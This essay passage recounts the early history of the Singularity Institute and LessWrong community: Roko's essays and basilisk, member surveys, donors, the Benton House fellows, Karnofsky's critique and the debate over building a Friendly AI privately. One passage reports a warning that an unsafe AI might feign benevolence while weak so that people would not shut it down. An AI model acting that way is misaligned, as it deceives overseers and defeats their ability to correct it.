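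Roko wrote that his relationships with his family had got worse and that his friends thought him weird. He said that someone "vitally important" in the movement, whom he wouldn't name, had a partner who pressed them to do less. He added that believing the world was in grave danger, and that only you and a few others understood this, "makes you feel like you are in a cult".

Roko didn't think a clear conscience would make up for this. Multifoliaterose had argued that people who gave a lot to carefully chosen charities would feel better about themselves. Roko replied that most people had found a cheaper way to feel good, by making a small donation and ignoring the numbers. Scope insensitivity, the error Yudkowsky had taught his readers to correct, let everyone else feel they had done enough.

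Some commenters told Roko to find friends who shared his values. One of these commenters, a programmer who went to the office once a week, thought the whole attitude was mistaken and that people could get good results while seeing themselves as "an amateur light-headed butterfly". Someone answered, "Butterflies don't work in coal mines." Around that time, the programmer and his colleagues launched a website with daily maps of the forest fires in Russia, which emergency teams used.

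The day after his essay, Roko posted a proposed solution to the altruist's burden. It included the thought experiment now known as Roko's basilisk, in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't do all they could to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, which made it famous. That December, Roko wrote that he wished he had never come across the link that first led him to transhumanism and the Singularity.

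Roko also recalled a senior member of the Singularity Institute criticising him for not being prepared, in theory, to suffer torture or rape for the cause. Carl Shulman recognised this as a garbled version of conversations he and Roko had while sharing rooms in Oxford. According to Shulman, they had been using extreme thought experiments to find out what each of them really valued, and neither was keen on huge sacrifices. He said he had criticised Roko for talking as though saving the world were his main motive when it plainly wasn't, and had wanted him to make more modest claims about his motives rather than greater sacrifices.

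Shulman said he often warned people against trying to live entirely for others. In his experience, their other needs weakened their resolve until they became exhausted or disillusioned and did less good than if they had led a balanced life. He preferred Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to how probable you think it is. Someone who gives utilitarianism 10 per cent of the seats and selfishness 90 per cent might donate part of his income to reducing existential risk and otherwise live as he likes.

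Shulman added that Vassar and most of the institute's staff thought much the same, and that he had never heard anyone there promise severe sacrifices. He was in a good position to know, though he was also defending his colleagues. The unhappy statements come from a handful of people who chose to post them, so they can't show how common the feeling was. But Shulman didn't dispute that Roko had been hurt. He thought he had "probably" been "a bit of a jerk" and should have separated his criticism of Roko's values from his criticism of the gap between those values and the way Roko talked.

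## How readers became donors, volunteers and fellows

For most of the group's first decade, readers who felt they ought to help save the world could do little except talk about it. One early member found the Extropians list in the late 1990s, probably through the technology site Slashdot, and followed Yudkowsky to SL4. Yudkowsky eventually convinced him that AI would be dangerous by default. The regulars began meeting in a chat channel, which he found great fun and a huge waste of time. They believed in the danger but didn't reason well enough to be useful. He remembers getting basic Bayesian reasoning so badly wrong that Yudkowsky, in frustration, wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem.

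The chat channel faded too. He read Overcoming Bias and LessWrong while he was busy with other things, and started seeing members in person only after he moved to Berkeley, where he shared a house with another SL4 veteran. By then, more than ten years had passed since he joined the Extropians list. He wrote this account long afterwards and admits he is unsure of the dates.

Mike Blume took much less time. He was a doctoral student in particle physics at Santa Barbara when his roommate told him to read the web comic xkcd. The comic mentioned Reddit, where people were posting links to Yudkowsky's essays. Kaj Sotala, who blogged as xuenay, interviewed him in *Travel diary, days 38-47*. Blume said the essays were very uncomfortable to read because he still considered himself a Christian. He had already thought through the arguments for atheism, but stopped because the conclusion scared him. The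 essays on self-deception persuaded him to accept it.

At this stage Blume was only vaguely aware that Yudkowsky worked on AI. When LessWrong opened, he posted questions there, such as how to raise rationalist children, and other users' votes made him one of the higher-ranked authors. Then Anna Salamon and her colleague Steve Rayhawk passed through Santa Barbara and held a meet-up. The next day Salamon talked with Blume about existential risk. She argued that billions of people could die, so anyone with one chance in a thousand of preventing it would save millions on average. He asked the physics office for a leave of absence, moved to Santa Clara for the summer of 2009 and never went back to his doctorate.

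Salamon's multiplication is correct. About 6.8 billion people were alive in 2009, and a thousandth of that is 6.8 million. But one in a thousand is a very high chance of one physics student changing the outcome. If a thousand recruits each had that chance independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63 per cent. At one in a billion, the same calculation gives about seven lives, which a doctor might save without having to accept any unusual claims about AI. Yudkowsky had declined to put a number on his own chances, so Blume had no good way of telling which estimate was closer.

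### What the first surveys counted

Few readers went as far as Blume. Scott Alexander, a blogger who then wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, surveyed the site's users in the spring of 2009 and again in late 2011. He published the answers in *Survey Results* and *2011 Survey Results* (2011).

| | 2009 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 166 | 1,090 |
| Men | 96% | 89% |
| Women | 3% | 8% |
| Mean age | 27 | 27 |
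| Atheists | 85% | 83% |
| Median estimate of the chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that kills over 90% of people | 80% | 80% |
| Median date given for the Singularity | 2067 | 2080 |
| Signed up for cryonics | 3 people | 47 people |

In 2011, 43 per cent of respondents were students and 38 per cent had no degree yet. About a third worked in or studied computer science, but only 43 people were involved in AI. Other blogs had brought in 259 respondents, friends had referred 121, and 196 had come through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction in which Yudkowsky taught his ideas through a scientifically minded Harry. Most respondents had not come from the old mailing lists or even from Overcoming Bias. The blog they named most often was Common Sense Atheism, whose author, Luke Muehlhauser, was by then the Singularity Institute's executive director.

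In 2011 Alexander also asked which existential risk people feared most. An engineered pandemic came first with 194 votes, ahead of unfriendly AI with 180 and nuclear war with 151. Two years after Yudkowsky founded the site, only about one respondent in six chose his main subject, unfriendly AI.

A commenter who analysed the 2011 data found that people with stronger ties to the site were more likely to choose AI. He measured these ties by how long people had been around, how much of the Sequences they had read and how many votes their posts had received. They were also more likely to expect a catastrophe and to judge actions by their consequences. The essays may have persuaded them, or people who already thought this way may have kept reading while others left. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and nobody surveyed the people who had left.

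The surveys also cannot show how many readers there were or what the typical one believed, because people chose whether to answer. Only 519 of the 1,090 respondents could be shown to have posted anything. Some people who had built their lives around the group never filled in a survey, because they only went to meet-ups or only used the chat channel. Most of the probability estimates barely changed between the two surveys, which Alexander took as a sign that they reflected prevailing rationalist opinion. But the estimates would also have stayed similar if the same kind of person had volunteered both times, whatever other readers believed.

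The survey question about 2100 also covered catastrophes short of extinction. One that killed 95 per cent of humanity would count, even though the survivors might rebuild. So a respondent who saw an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe may have thought extinction much less likely than one in five.

The surveys are more useful for showing how few people took the next step. In the 2011 survey, 231 respondents had been to a LessWrong meet-up. Far fewer people had lived and worked with the institute.

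### Summits and donors

The institute's most public event was the Singularity Summit, a conference it founded in 2006 with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, the investor and PayPal co-founder. The first summit took place at Stanford, and later ones were held in the Bay Area or New York. Speakers at the first included Bostrom, Drexler and More, but also Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who had written a book against re-engineering human beings. Horgan, the journalist whose interview with Yudkowsky had gone badly, spoke in 2008.

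Admission to the summit was free until 2008, when the institute started charging and taking sponsors. The 2007 summit cost the institute $101,577. According to *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a LessWrong reader's study of the institute's tax filings, the 2010 summit was supposed to be the largest so far and was the first to bring in more than it cost. The reader thought hundreds of thousands of people had watched recordings online, and valued the summit mainly for introducing people to one another and making strange ideas seem less shocking. It is unknown how many of the audience went on to help the institute.

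The same reader found that the institute had run a surplus in every year but one and depended on a few rich people, having expected it to lose money and live on small gifts from enthusiasts. In 2007 three donors gave $323,000 between them: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert F. Zahra Jr and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Even so, the institute's reserves would not have covered a year's spending.

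Thiel was still the largest donor four years later. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. His notes (Karnofsky, 2011) record an income of $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, of which Thiel gave $250,000, or between 36 and 50 per cent. Annual spending was around $500,000. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000 and Salamon $36,000, which were modest salaries for the Bay Area.

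Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became a donor after reading the arguments and trying to refute them. The institute told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal and had found nobody. In a published conversation with Karnofsky, Tallinn also praised the summit as a place to discuss and spread the ideas (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). He searched harder than most donors do, but a few days of conversation in one region is a limited test, and many of the people best placed to object had never studied the argument.

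The reader who went through the tax filings also became a donor. He began by pledging to pay for somebody's place at a short rationality course, and after his study he decided to give more, once he had worked out an amount that would not annoy his wife. He judged the institute's use of money "highly efficient" because it had added programmes while cutting its officers' pay. He acknowledged that tax documents provide limited information, and asked how donors could ever check the value of the research itself.

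### The house on Benton Street

The institute took on summer interns in 2008 and started its Visiting Fellows programme in 2009. Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, described how 15 LessWrong users had spent the summer in a big house in Santa Clara with whiteboards and projects for reducing existential risk. She now invited people to come at any time of year. "It felt like I was learning to think," she wrote of her own experience. Another member forwarded her message to SL4, so the invitation also reached readers of the old mailing list.

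The house stood on Benton Street, and people called it Benton House. The fellows left in late 2010 for a larger place in Berkeley. Yudkowsky had no part in running the programme. In early 2011 all the fellows got free room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month. This cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, more than a third of the institute's spending.

Karnofsky's notes include a claim that the programme had "almost paid for itself" in donations. If that was true for a full year at this cost, the fellows and their contacts must have supplied at least 40 per cent of what the institute received from everyone except Thiel. That is possible, but the institute gave no figures to support it.

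In 2009 fellows and staff presented papers on subjects such as arms control and machine ethics at conferences on computing and philosophy in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Blume helped with the mathematics of one paper but decided that other people were much more productive at writing papers. He became the house's computer technician instead, and set up a private copy of LessWrong where the fellows could discuss their projects.

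There wasn't much of a timetable, which Sotala found hard at first. The house later introduced a points system that let people choose their own projects but gave them some guidance on which were the most valuable. Whoever felt like it cooked for ten. When Blume arrived there was one car, with a manual gearbox, and only Salamon could drive it. Blume got his licence at 24 to help.

By the time Sotala interviewed him, Blume was an intern at a start-up that another supporter, Rolf Nelson, was running from the sunroom. They were building a website to collect good and bad reviews of popular science books. Blume wanted to get a steady programming job and pay for food and housing for two or three full-time interns. He saw the house as a way to start a community of capable people who would keep working on the problem and think of new solutions.

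When Sotala asked Blume how likely humanity was to survive, Blume answered that "folks smarter than me" seemed to put the chance of extinction at something like 60 per cent. He had given up his doctorate because of that danger, but he was taking the size of it on trust. In his defence, hardly anyone could check such a number. But he was far more pessimistic than the typical respondent to the surveys, and most of the people he talked to now lived in the same house.

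### What separated Benton House from later groups

Blume described the house again fifteen years later. In August 2025 the magazine *Asterisk* published *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* by Ozy Brennan, a writer who belongs to the community. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with various small groups on the community's edges, and also talked to people who remembered its early years. The interviewees included former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. They probably told Brennan things they would have kept from a reporter, but friends are also harder to write about critically.

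Blume told Brennan that he had been depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined. In the mornings at Benton House he reminded himself that the lightcone, the group's word for the future of the observable universe, "depends on me getting out of bed". He added that nobody can live like that forever. He learned to drive, got his first programming job and played games in which people practised judging how sure they were. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health.

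This agrees well with what he told Sotala at the time. The main difference is that he did not mention the depression then, although he did talk about his trouble with organisation and self-discipline. Someone else from a group that had turned out well remembered writing LessWrong posts, helping a person immigrate and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

The groups that went wrong came later, in the 2010s and 2020s, and Brennan discusses three of them. At Leverage Research, some staff came to believe in demons. The leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, was accused of rape. The third was a small group linked to six violent deaths. None of the three had a part in the Singularity Institute's programme of 2009 and 2010.

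Brennan concluded that the difference between the groups that worked well and those that went wrong lay in what people did all day. Groups tended to work well if they were learning to program, writing for the public or building something, and to go wrong if they spent their time in very long conversations about psychology and one another. A member of one troubled group recalled tense ten-hour discussions of what it meant that somebody had eaten the last chip. Brennan had first thought the explanation was that the troubled groups attracted vulnerable people, such as the mentally ill, the unemployed and those whose families had cut them off. Many members were vulnerable, which made it harder for them to leave, but Blume had been vulnerable too and believed in the cause as firmly as anyone.

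Leverage provides the best evidence because it contained many small research groups. Those with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly healthy, while those whose members spent hours at a time probing each other's minds did worst. People inside Leverage had noticed this pattern. Comparing groups within one organisation avoids some of the differences that complicate a comparison between Benton House and Black Lotus, though Leverage's groups may still have attracted different kinds of people.

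Ten interviews can't establish a cause. A group that is already falling apart will spend more time discussing its members' feelings, so the long conversations may have been partly a symptom. Another of Brennan's interviewees thought that the early community had been small enough to look after people, and that its members stopped helping newcomers once they were doing well themselves. Brennan was not convinced, since people had been hurt in the early community too and the later one still helps many. It's also possible that rationalist groups go wrong no more often than other groups, but in ways that make more interesting stories.

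Most of the interviewees insisted that the beliefs themselves caused much of the damage. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, which means working out what follows from a belief and acting on it. This works well if the belief is right, but a person who acts on a wrong belief has also given up the ordinary habits that might have limited the harm. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups, said that some rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Blume had done this with his 60 per cent, but it led him to get a driving licence and a job.

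Brennan partly blames the Sequences, which seemed to promise readers a way of thinking that would solve their problems and a place among the few who would shape humanity's future. Most people don't have the skills for AI research or policy. A reader who believes that nothing else matters but can't do this work may join any project that offers a part in it. Brennan wants the community to be more honest about this and to talk more about ethical injunctions, the rules against doing harm that Yudkowsky urged on his readers in 2008.

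### Karnofsky's assessment of the institute

Brennan also advises people to choose work where something outside the group shows whether they are succeeding. Karnofsky had wanted the Singularity Institute to do the same. His organisation, GiveWell, looked for charities that could show results, and some of its followers kept asking about the institute. In a June blog post, GiveWell (2010) agreed that AI carried enormous risks and said it was a shame that so many people laughed them off, but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

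In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky told the staff that he accepted many of their most controversial views but doubted that they were the right team. He said that if they had rare insight, they should be able to turn it into something outsiders would find impressive, such as a patent or a product that sold. The staff answered that publishing anything useful for building general AI could help someone build a dangerous one. Karnofsky suggested harmless applications, such as speech recognition or translation, and they disagreed about that too.

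The institute's worry was reasonable on its own terms, but it left an outsider with almost nothing to judge by. The staff accepted that he could fairly wait for results. They also agreed with him that a tiny chance of success was not reason enough to give, though some of their supporters argued that it was.

In May of the following year, Karnofsky (2012) posted his full assessment on LessWrong and concluded that donors should withhold their money from the institute. He now also rejected part of its argument. He thought that even if a hundred brilliant people had checked an AI's design, the AI would be more than 90 per cent likely to turn out as badly as an unfriendly one, because nobody could test the theory first. He preferred what he called tool AI. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, but the driver decides whether to take it. He thought very powerful AI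 could work in the same way and that the institute had ignored the possibility.

Yudkowsky replied that calling a system a tool doesn't make it much easier to get its mathematics right. Another commenter pointed out that a person following a long and complicated plan from such a system might not understand what the plan was for.

The rest of the assessment was about the institute as an organisation. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little, but he did not think they showed that their author was unusually rational. He compared them to a good series of essays about what makes a basketball player great, which someone could write without being able to play. He suspected that the staff attributed disagreement to other people's inferior reasoning when they should have been improving their own arguments. He thought the best-known supporters, Thiel and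 Kurzweil, probably didn't share the institute's views. In their summit talks, Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from openness and strong institutions.

Karnofsky also complained that the staff did little of the work the institute existed to do. In the 2011 interview they had told him that Vassar was planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects like diet, and that Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. In 2009 somebody had stolen $118,803 from the institute, 22 per cent of that year's budget. Karnofsky considered the theft a major failure of hiring or financial control and had seen no satisfactory public explanation.

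Muehlhauser had read a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and agreed with most of its complaints about past competence. He had arrived as an intern with no management experience. In the comments on the post, he explained that he solved most problems by reading what experts recommended, asking people who had done the same thing before, and following their advice. When he phoned the institute's official advisers, most were pleasantly surprised. The usual reaction was "Nobody from SingInst has ever asked me for advice before!"

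Yudkowsky was just as frank, writing, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this." The people he had hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either. The institute had lasted long enough to find Muehlhauser only because donors kept paying.

Insiders also had different ideas of what the Fellows programme had been for. One said that much of its purpose had been to develop people for useful roles, including replacing the management. Another had never heard of this, and recalled that the points system rewarded conference papers, votes on LessWrong, cleaning and giving people lifts, but no administrative work apart from looking after the house. When he offered to help run the institute, he was told that he was "too competent" and should do something more useful, like start another business.

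One commenter, who had seen several small charities take years to learn how to run themselves, thought the institute had been quite normal. Another worried that if the staff had overlooked standard advice on running a charity, they might also have overlooked basic points when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Bad bookkeeping is weak evidence of whether someone is right about superintelligence, but management was one of the few things donors could check when the institute asked them to trust its judgement in a field where nobody could yet check the results.

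Muehlhauser answered at length that July. He reported that two former employees had stolen the money, and that the institute had won court judgments against both but had so far recovered only several thousand dollars. At least three people now checked the accounts. He explained that the staff had concentrated on building a movement because a serious Friendly AI team would need a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and they had neither. He admitted that they had often overestimated their own rationality, but denied that a lack of worldly success proved much, arguing that rationality only weakly predicts success.

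That last answer gives the institute a defense against Karnofsky's test, but if being more rational makes so little difference to ordinary projects, it is hard to see why donors should expect it to make a large difference to a much harder one.

One reader, who had often heard on LessWrong that the institute was a good place to give, found Karnofsky's case against donating very persuasive. Two others donated $3,000 and $1,100 in response to Muehlhauser's post.

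## The plan to build a Friendly AI themselves, and the members who objected

The Singularity Institute ran summits and took in fellows, but its founders had set it up to build an AI. In its first tax filing, they gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky still gave this as its aim in a talk that went online in 2011. His argument for building one was "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." His job as a research fellow was to work out how to build it and then build it.

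### From an open industry to a private team

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had at first called for a whole industry rather than one team, because he thought a project working alone would use up all its resources writing and debugging a few simple programs. Programmers anywhere would be free to use and improve the core design, as they already did with the Linux operating system. Businesses would use it to find bugs and write software more cheaply. The institute would then draw on all this work to build the seed AI.

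By April 2001 Yudkowsky had dropped most of this plan. He added a note to it saying that the institute no longer intended to work in the open and that a private team would design the seed AI in three stages. He thought he now understood the problem better and that it might take fewer resources. This was his judgement of his own designs, and no working program had shown it to be right. He kept the idea of an AI industry as a fallback, and it turned out to be the better forecast of how people would build powerful AI.

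Yudkowsky had always cared more about talent than numbers. The AI pioneer John McCarthy once said that the field needed 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Yudkowsky wanted to be the Drexler of superhuman AI, and hoped that "another 0.3 Manhattan projects and 1.0 Drexlers is enough". His plan didn't depend on finding more geniuses, because he thought his existing ideas were good enough. He still expected to laugh at them in five years. In his 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", he wrote that Friendly AI needed considerably more money than it had, but he feared that a Manhattan Project so early would mostly add noise.

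He also preferred to avoid attention. He had once planned to run the final program on computers spread across the internet, but dropped that plan largely because it would have given regulators and protesters a target. If governments restricted AI anyway, he wanted Singularitarians to be ready to evade the rules, and he mentioned moving the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. He wrote this while he still trusted a superintelligence to be good. After he changed his mind, he had a stronger reason for secrecy, which his staff later gave to Karnofsky.

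The team also needed a theory of Friendly AI, and *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) offered one in nearly 300 pages. The AI would treat what its programmers told it about right and wrong as evidence about a goal it did not yet fully know. If the programmers had made a mistake, the AI could correct it and would have no reason to defend it. Goertzel called the text "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

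In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a goal for the AI, which he first called Collective Volition and later Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act on the wishes that humanity would share.

By the mid-2000s the plan was for a few exceptional people to finish the theory, write a seed AI around it, check the design until they were sure of it, and start it before anyone else started one designed with less care. The AI would improve itself, prevent other catastrophes and carry out humanity's considered wishes. Members later called such a machine a sovereign AI, because it would act on its own for humanity's good instead of taking orders. The team had to build the AI as well as develop the theory, because Yudkowsky did not believe anyone could add friendliness to somebody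 else's finished AI.

### Doubts on SL4

In October 2004 the institute was asking SL4's readers for donations, and some of them suggested changes. Jeff Medina thought Yudkowsky should publish in journals and look for a university post. Another member objected that Yudkowsky had no doctorate. Medina replied that many journals hide authors' names from their reviewers, that the physicist Freeman Dyson had no doctorate either, and that a few universities award one for work already published. Medina's proposal would have put the theory in front of people outside the group without changing the plan.

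The next day, 23 October, Wei Dai questioned the plan itself in a message that Timelines lists as "SIAI's direction". He quoted the message twenty-one years later in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). Dai suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring other routes to the Singularity, such as studying human cognition and planning how to make people smarter once the technology existed.

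The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complained that Yudkowsky had discounted the role of politics before the Singularity. Yudkowsky had hoped that an AI serving everyone's wishes would leave nobody with a motive to fight over who built it. Hibbard, who wanted governments to allow AI but regulate it, found it hard to imagine a safe Singularity created in secret. He had a point. Governments would lose their motive to fight only if they believed what the builders said about their machine, and a team working in secret gives them little reason to believe it.

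### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

As the institute's director of research, Goertzel had directed only one project, OpenCog, an open-source AI that the institute and his own company had funded in 2008. When he blogged about the project in 2010, readers influenced by the institute filled the comments, saying they hoped he would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. One told him that going ahead without being 100 per cent sure it was safe meant "committing the Holocaust".

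Goertzel (2010) answered them that October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, and XiXiDu pointed LessWrong's readers to the essay. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds an advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AI could do this but denied that anyone had shown it to be likely. He said he had read or skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding the argument set out clearly.

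Goertzel therefore put the argument together himself, in the version that the think tank IEET also published. It included the familiar claims that most possible minds would not care about people and that an AI would improve itself very suddenly. It also held that human values are fragile, so that an AI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them. Goertzel found the claim about possible minds reasonably plausible and the others much less so. He thought human values were robust, since they had already changed many times. He also expected AI to approach the level of a very bright person gradually, which would give people time to learn from it.

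Goertzel doubted that a proof of safety was possible. A proof about a physical computer depends on the laws of physics, which physicists revise, and nobody knew how to turn "friendly to humans" into a precise mathematical goal. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to run.

His alternative was to build simple general AIs, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, and study how they behaved. Once scientists had a theory based on these experiments, humanity could decide together whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that would guard against dangerous technology. But Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues warned in their summary of the risks that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence while it was weak, since people would otherwise shut it down. Tests on early systems could therefore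 reassure people wrongly.

AI companies have since roughly followed Goertzel's approach of building systems first and studying them afterwards, though mostly with designs unlike his. The collective decision he counted on has not happened. He had given one reason himself when he wrote that humanity would never voluntarily halt technological progress, so it is odd that he listed a pause among the options.

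### Making people smarter first

Dai returned to his own alternative in July 2011 in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, where he asked which way the community should nudge the future. He suspected that Yudkowsky instead asked what quest to embark on to save the world, and he worried that thinking about quests brings out people's wish to look good more than their ability to plan.

His main argument was that humans might not be intelligent enough to build a Friendly AI. They seemed to him at best just barely smart enough to build any superintelligence. A friendly one must be at least as hard to build as an unfriendly one, and it would be a strange coincidence if both required exactly the same intelligence. If a Friendly AI needed, say, ten people with an IQ of 200, there was no point in starting now. He also thought people of middling ability were the most likely to build a dangerous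 AI by accident, because less able people couldn't build one at all and more able people would see the danger.

Dai therefore proposed to delay AI and raise human intelligence first, which is known as intelligence augmentation. Cloning or embryo selection could produce many more people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, and they could work on Friendly AI as adults. Other routes were drugs, brain surgery, or copying human minds into computers and improving them there. He thought that if something went wrong, the future would be more likely to still reflect human values to some extent. Dai later credited the idea to Vinge, whose 1993 essay he had read in college, and Shulman, who had written about repeated embryo selection in 2009.

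Dai called cloning and embryo selection "known ways" of increasing the number of geniuses, but nobody had cloned a human being, and geneticists couldn't yet predict intelligence from an embryo's DNA.

One reader objected to the argument from coincidence, arguing that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence. The reader noted that humans invented windmills and, much later, space shuttles, without becoming more intelligent in between. Dai replied that he was thinking of the next hundred years at most, because after that, smarter humans or copied minds would probably arrive without anyone's help. Others doubted that geniuses would choose to work on safety. Dai expected geniuses to see the danger more clearly and to find safety work easier, so they would be less tempted to skip it.

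He also quoted Yudkowsky's reasons for putting AI first, from the 2008 chapter. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "pleasantly surprised" if enhanced humans built a Friendly AI before anyone else got the chance. But if building an AI was easier than enhancing a brain, as building a jumbo jet is easier than inflating a bird to the same size, waiting could be fatal. If enhancement was much easier, working on Friendly AI in the meantime would do no harm. Yudkowsky thought holding back would help in only a small range of cases. He was not very confident of this, though, and wrote that if somebody found an easier and safer technique that was powerful enough, "I may switch jobs."

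Dai answered with a scenario he thought quite plausible, in which a dangerous AI is about as hard to build as enhanced humans and a Friendly AI is much harder. The Friendly AI project would then have little chance of finishing in time, but it would take money and talent away from enhancement, its ideas would leak to less careful builders, and it might produce a dangerous AI by accident. Dai added that it is hard to campaign against AI while trying to build one.

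This was the weak point in Yudkowsky's reasoning, since he had treated work on Friendly AI as having almost no side effects. Dai's plan was also weak, because it needed a lot of time. If someone had started selecting embryos in 2012, the oldest children would now be about fourteen, and AI systems already do much of the leading laboratories' research. The plan could only have worked if AI had also been successfully delayed.

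Dai may have had more support than the public discussion suggests. Justin Shovelain, another member of the community, had circulated a draft arguing for intelligence augmentation first, and told Dai that most of the two dozen or so people who saw it agreed or nearly agreed. Dai left the subject to Shovelain and heard no more about it. In 2025 Dai said he suspected that Yudkowsky's optimism about building a Friendly AI directly had something to do with this, but that he had no direct evidence. Someone who now favours augmentation remembered people telling him, wrongly, that MIRI was surely already working on it, and thought this false impression might have kept others away.

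### Whether a careful team would stop

In 2011 Shulman argued that one of the main reasons to organise a small team was to have people who could "actually stop and abandon" a line of research they couldn't show to be safe. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire". A company with investors, or a government project in an arms race, would find it much harder to stop.

Dai was not reassured. In May 2012 he asked on LessWrong how anyone could ensure that a Friendly AI team would be sane enough, and in August 2013 he wrote another post about the institute's plan to build a Friendly AI itself. If the team came up with new theories like Solomonoff induction, the method of assigning probabilities that had caused trouble in Pascal's mugging, he didn't know how it could ever be confident that they were final. When a reader noticed that he was due to attend a MIRI workshop and asked whether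 he was making the problem worse, Dai replied that he was human, had conflicting motives, and was very curious about what the others would do with decision theory.

Shulman's prediction later came true in one respect. MIRI started a new research programme in 2017 and kept most of it confidential. In December 2020 it announced that its senior staff had lost faith in this work and were looking for another plan. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, credited Shulman with foreseeing this. But Dai had worried about a team that wrongly believed it had succeeded, and MIRI never had a design that looked ready, so it never had to decide against starting one.

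### The argument reopened in 2025

In December 2025 Dai argued that the plan had been bad even given what people knew at the time. MIRI had abandoned it mainly because alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goals, had turned out to be so hard. Dai thought the plan would have been wrong even if alignment had been easy, and he blamed its supporters for keeping the other objections out of the community's thinking. One of these objections was that the plan had drawn rivals into the race. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied with a long comment that he described as about three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. He also pointed out that he hadn't been around at the time of the plan.

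Dai complained that the institute was "rolling their own metaethics", the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Programmers have a rule against writing their own cryptography when experts have tested something better, and Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptographic library, thought the rule applied even more strongly here. A sovereign AI would act on its builders' view of morality everywhere and perhaps forever. He thought it was wrong to work out answers to a deadline and build them into a machine when most professional philosophers rejected those answers.

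A commenter asked what he would say to someone who thought academic philosophy too broken to defer to. The Sequences had taught readers to reject widely held beliefs, such as belief in God, when the evidence was against them. But the same commenter noted that it is much easier to be sure everyone else is wrong than to be sure you are right. Even if philosophers had nothing useful to offer, the institute would have needed good grounds for its own theory.

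Dai also thought a small team would miss things. He wrote of "illegible" problems, meaning dangers that people either don't see or can't easily explain to those in charge. In cryptography, anyone with a motive to break a system can examine the published proofs that it is secure, yet false assumptions in such proofs have sometimes gone unnoticed for years. A small team would have to avoid such mistakes while working quickly and secretly on something far less well understood.

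If a design has twenty hidden faults, any of which would be fatal, and the team has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, its chance of finding all twenty is only about 36 per cent. If a large open community had a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each fault, its chance of finding them all would be about 98 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the faults in a real design might not be independent, but the example shows why Dai wanted outside scrutiny. He concluded that the plan was either pointless, because a cautious team would never feel sure enough to start its AI, or reckless, because a team that started it anyway would be risking everyone's lives.

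One of his critics thought this proved too much, because experts do build cryptographic systems that are very probably secure, and they know which assumptions the security depends on. The critic argued that an expert might still be able to know when a system is safe, even if other people are overconfident. This is partly right, but cryptographers gained their confidence through decades of public attacks on one another's work, and nobody could have tested a superintelligence that way before it started.

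The remaining objections were about power and consent. If the plan had succeeded, a small group would at some point have had the power to alter or destroy the world, whatever its intentions. Dai was sure that most people would not have trusted MIRI with that power if they had known about the plan. He cited the Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 petition against building superintelligence without "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe.

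Byrnes agreed that these were terrible features of the plan, but he argued that every other plan had them too. He expected somebody to build a superintelligence eventually, and thought everyone would then probably die. Even an international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, would make up its own metaethics if it considered the subject at all. It would overlook hidden problems, put a few key people within reach of enormous power, and endanger billions who had never agreed to it. If it waited for a global consensus, someone else would build a superintelligence first. Byrnes had always understood the institute's case to be that its plan was very bad and all the others were worse, so a list of the plan's faults could not refute that case.

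He is right that people have to choose between plans. If humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving without the team's AI, and the team gives its own design a 20 per cent chance, starting it would double humanity's chance of survival. But this reasoning is dangerous, because it would justify starting an AI that the team thinks has an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone. The team would also have to estimate the 10 per cent itself, and after spending years preparing to save the world, it would probably put that number too low.

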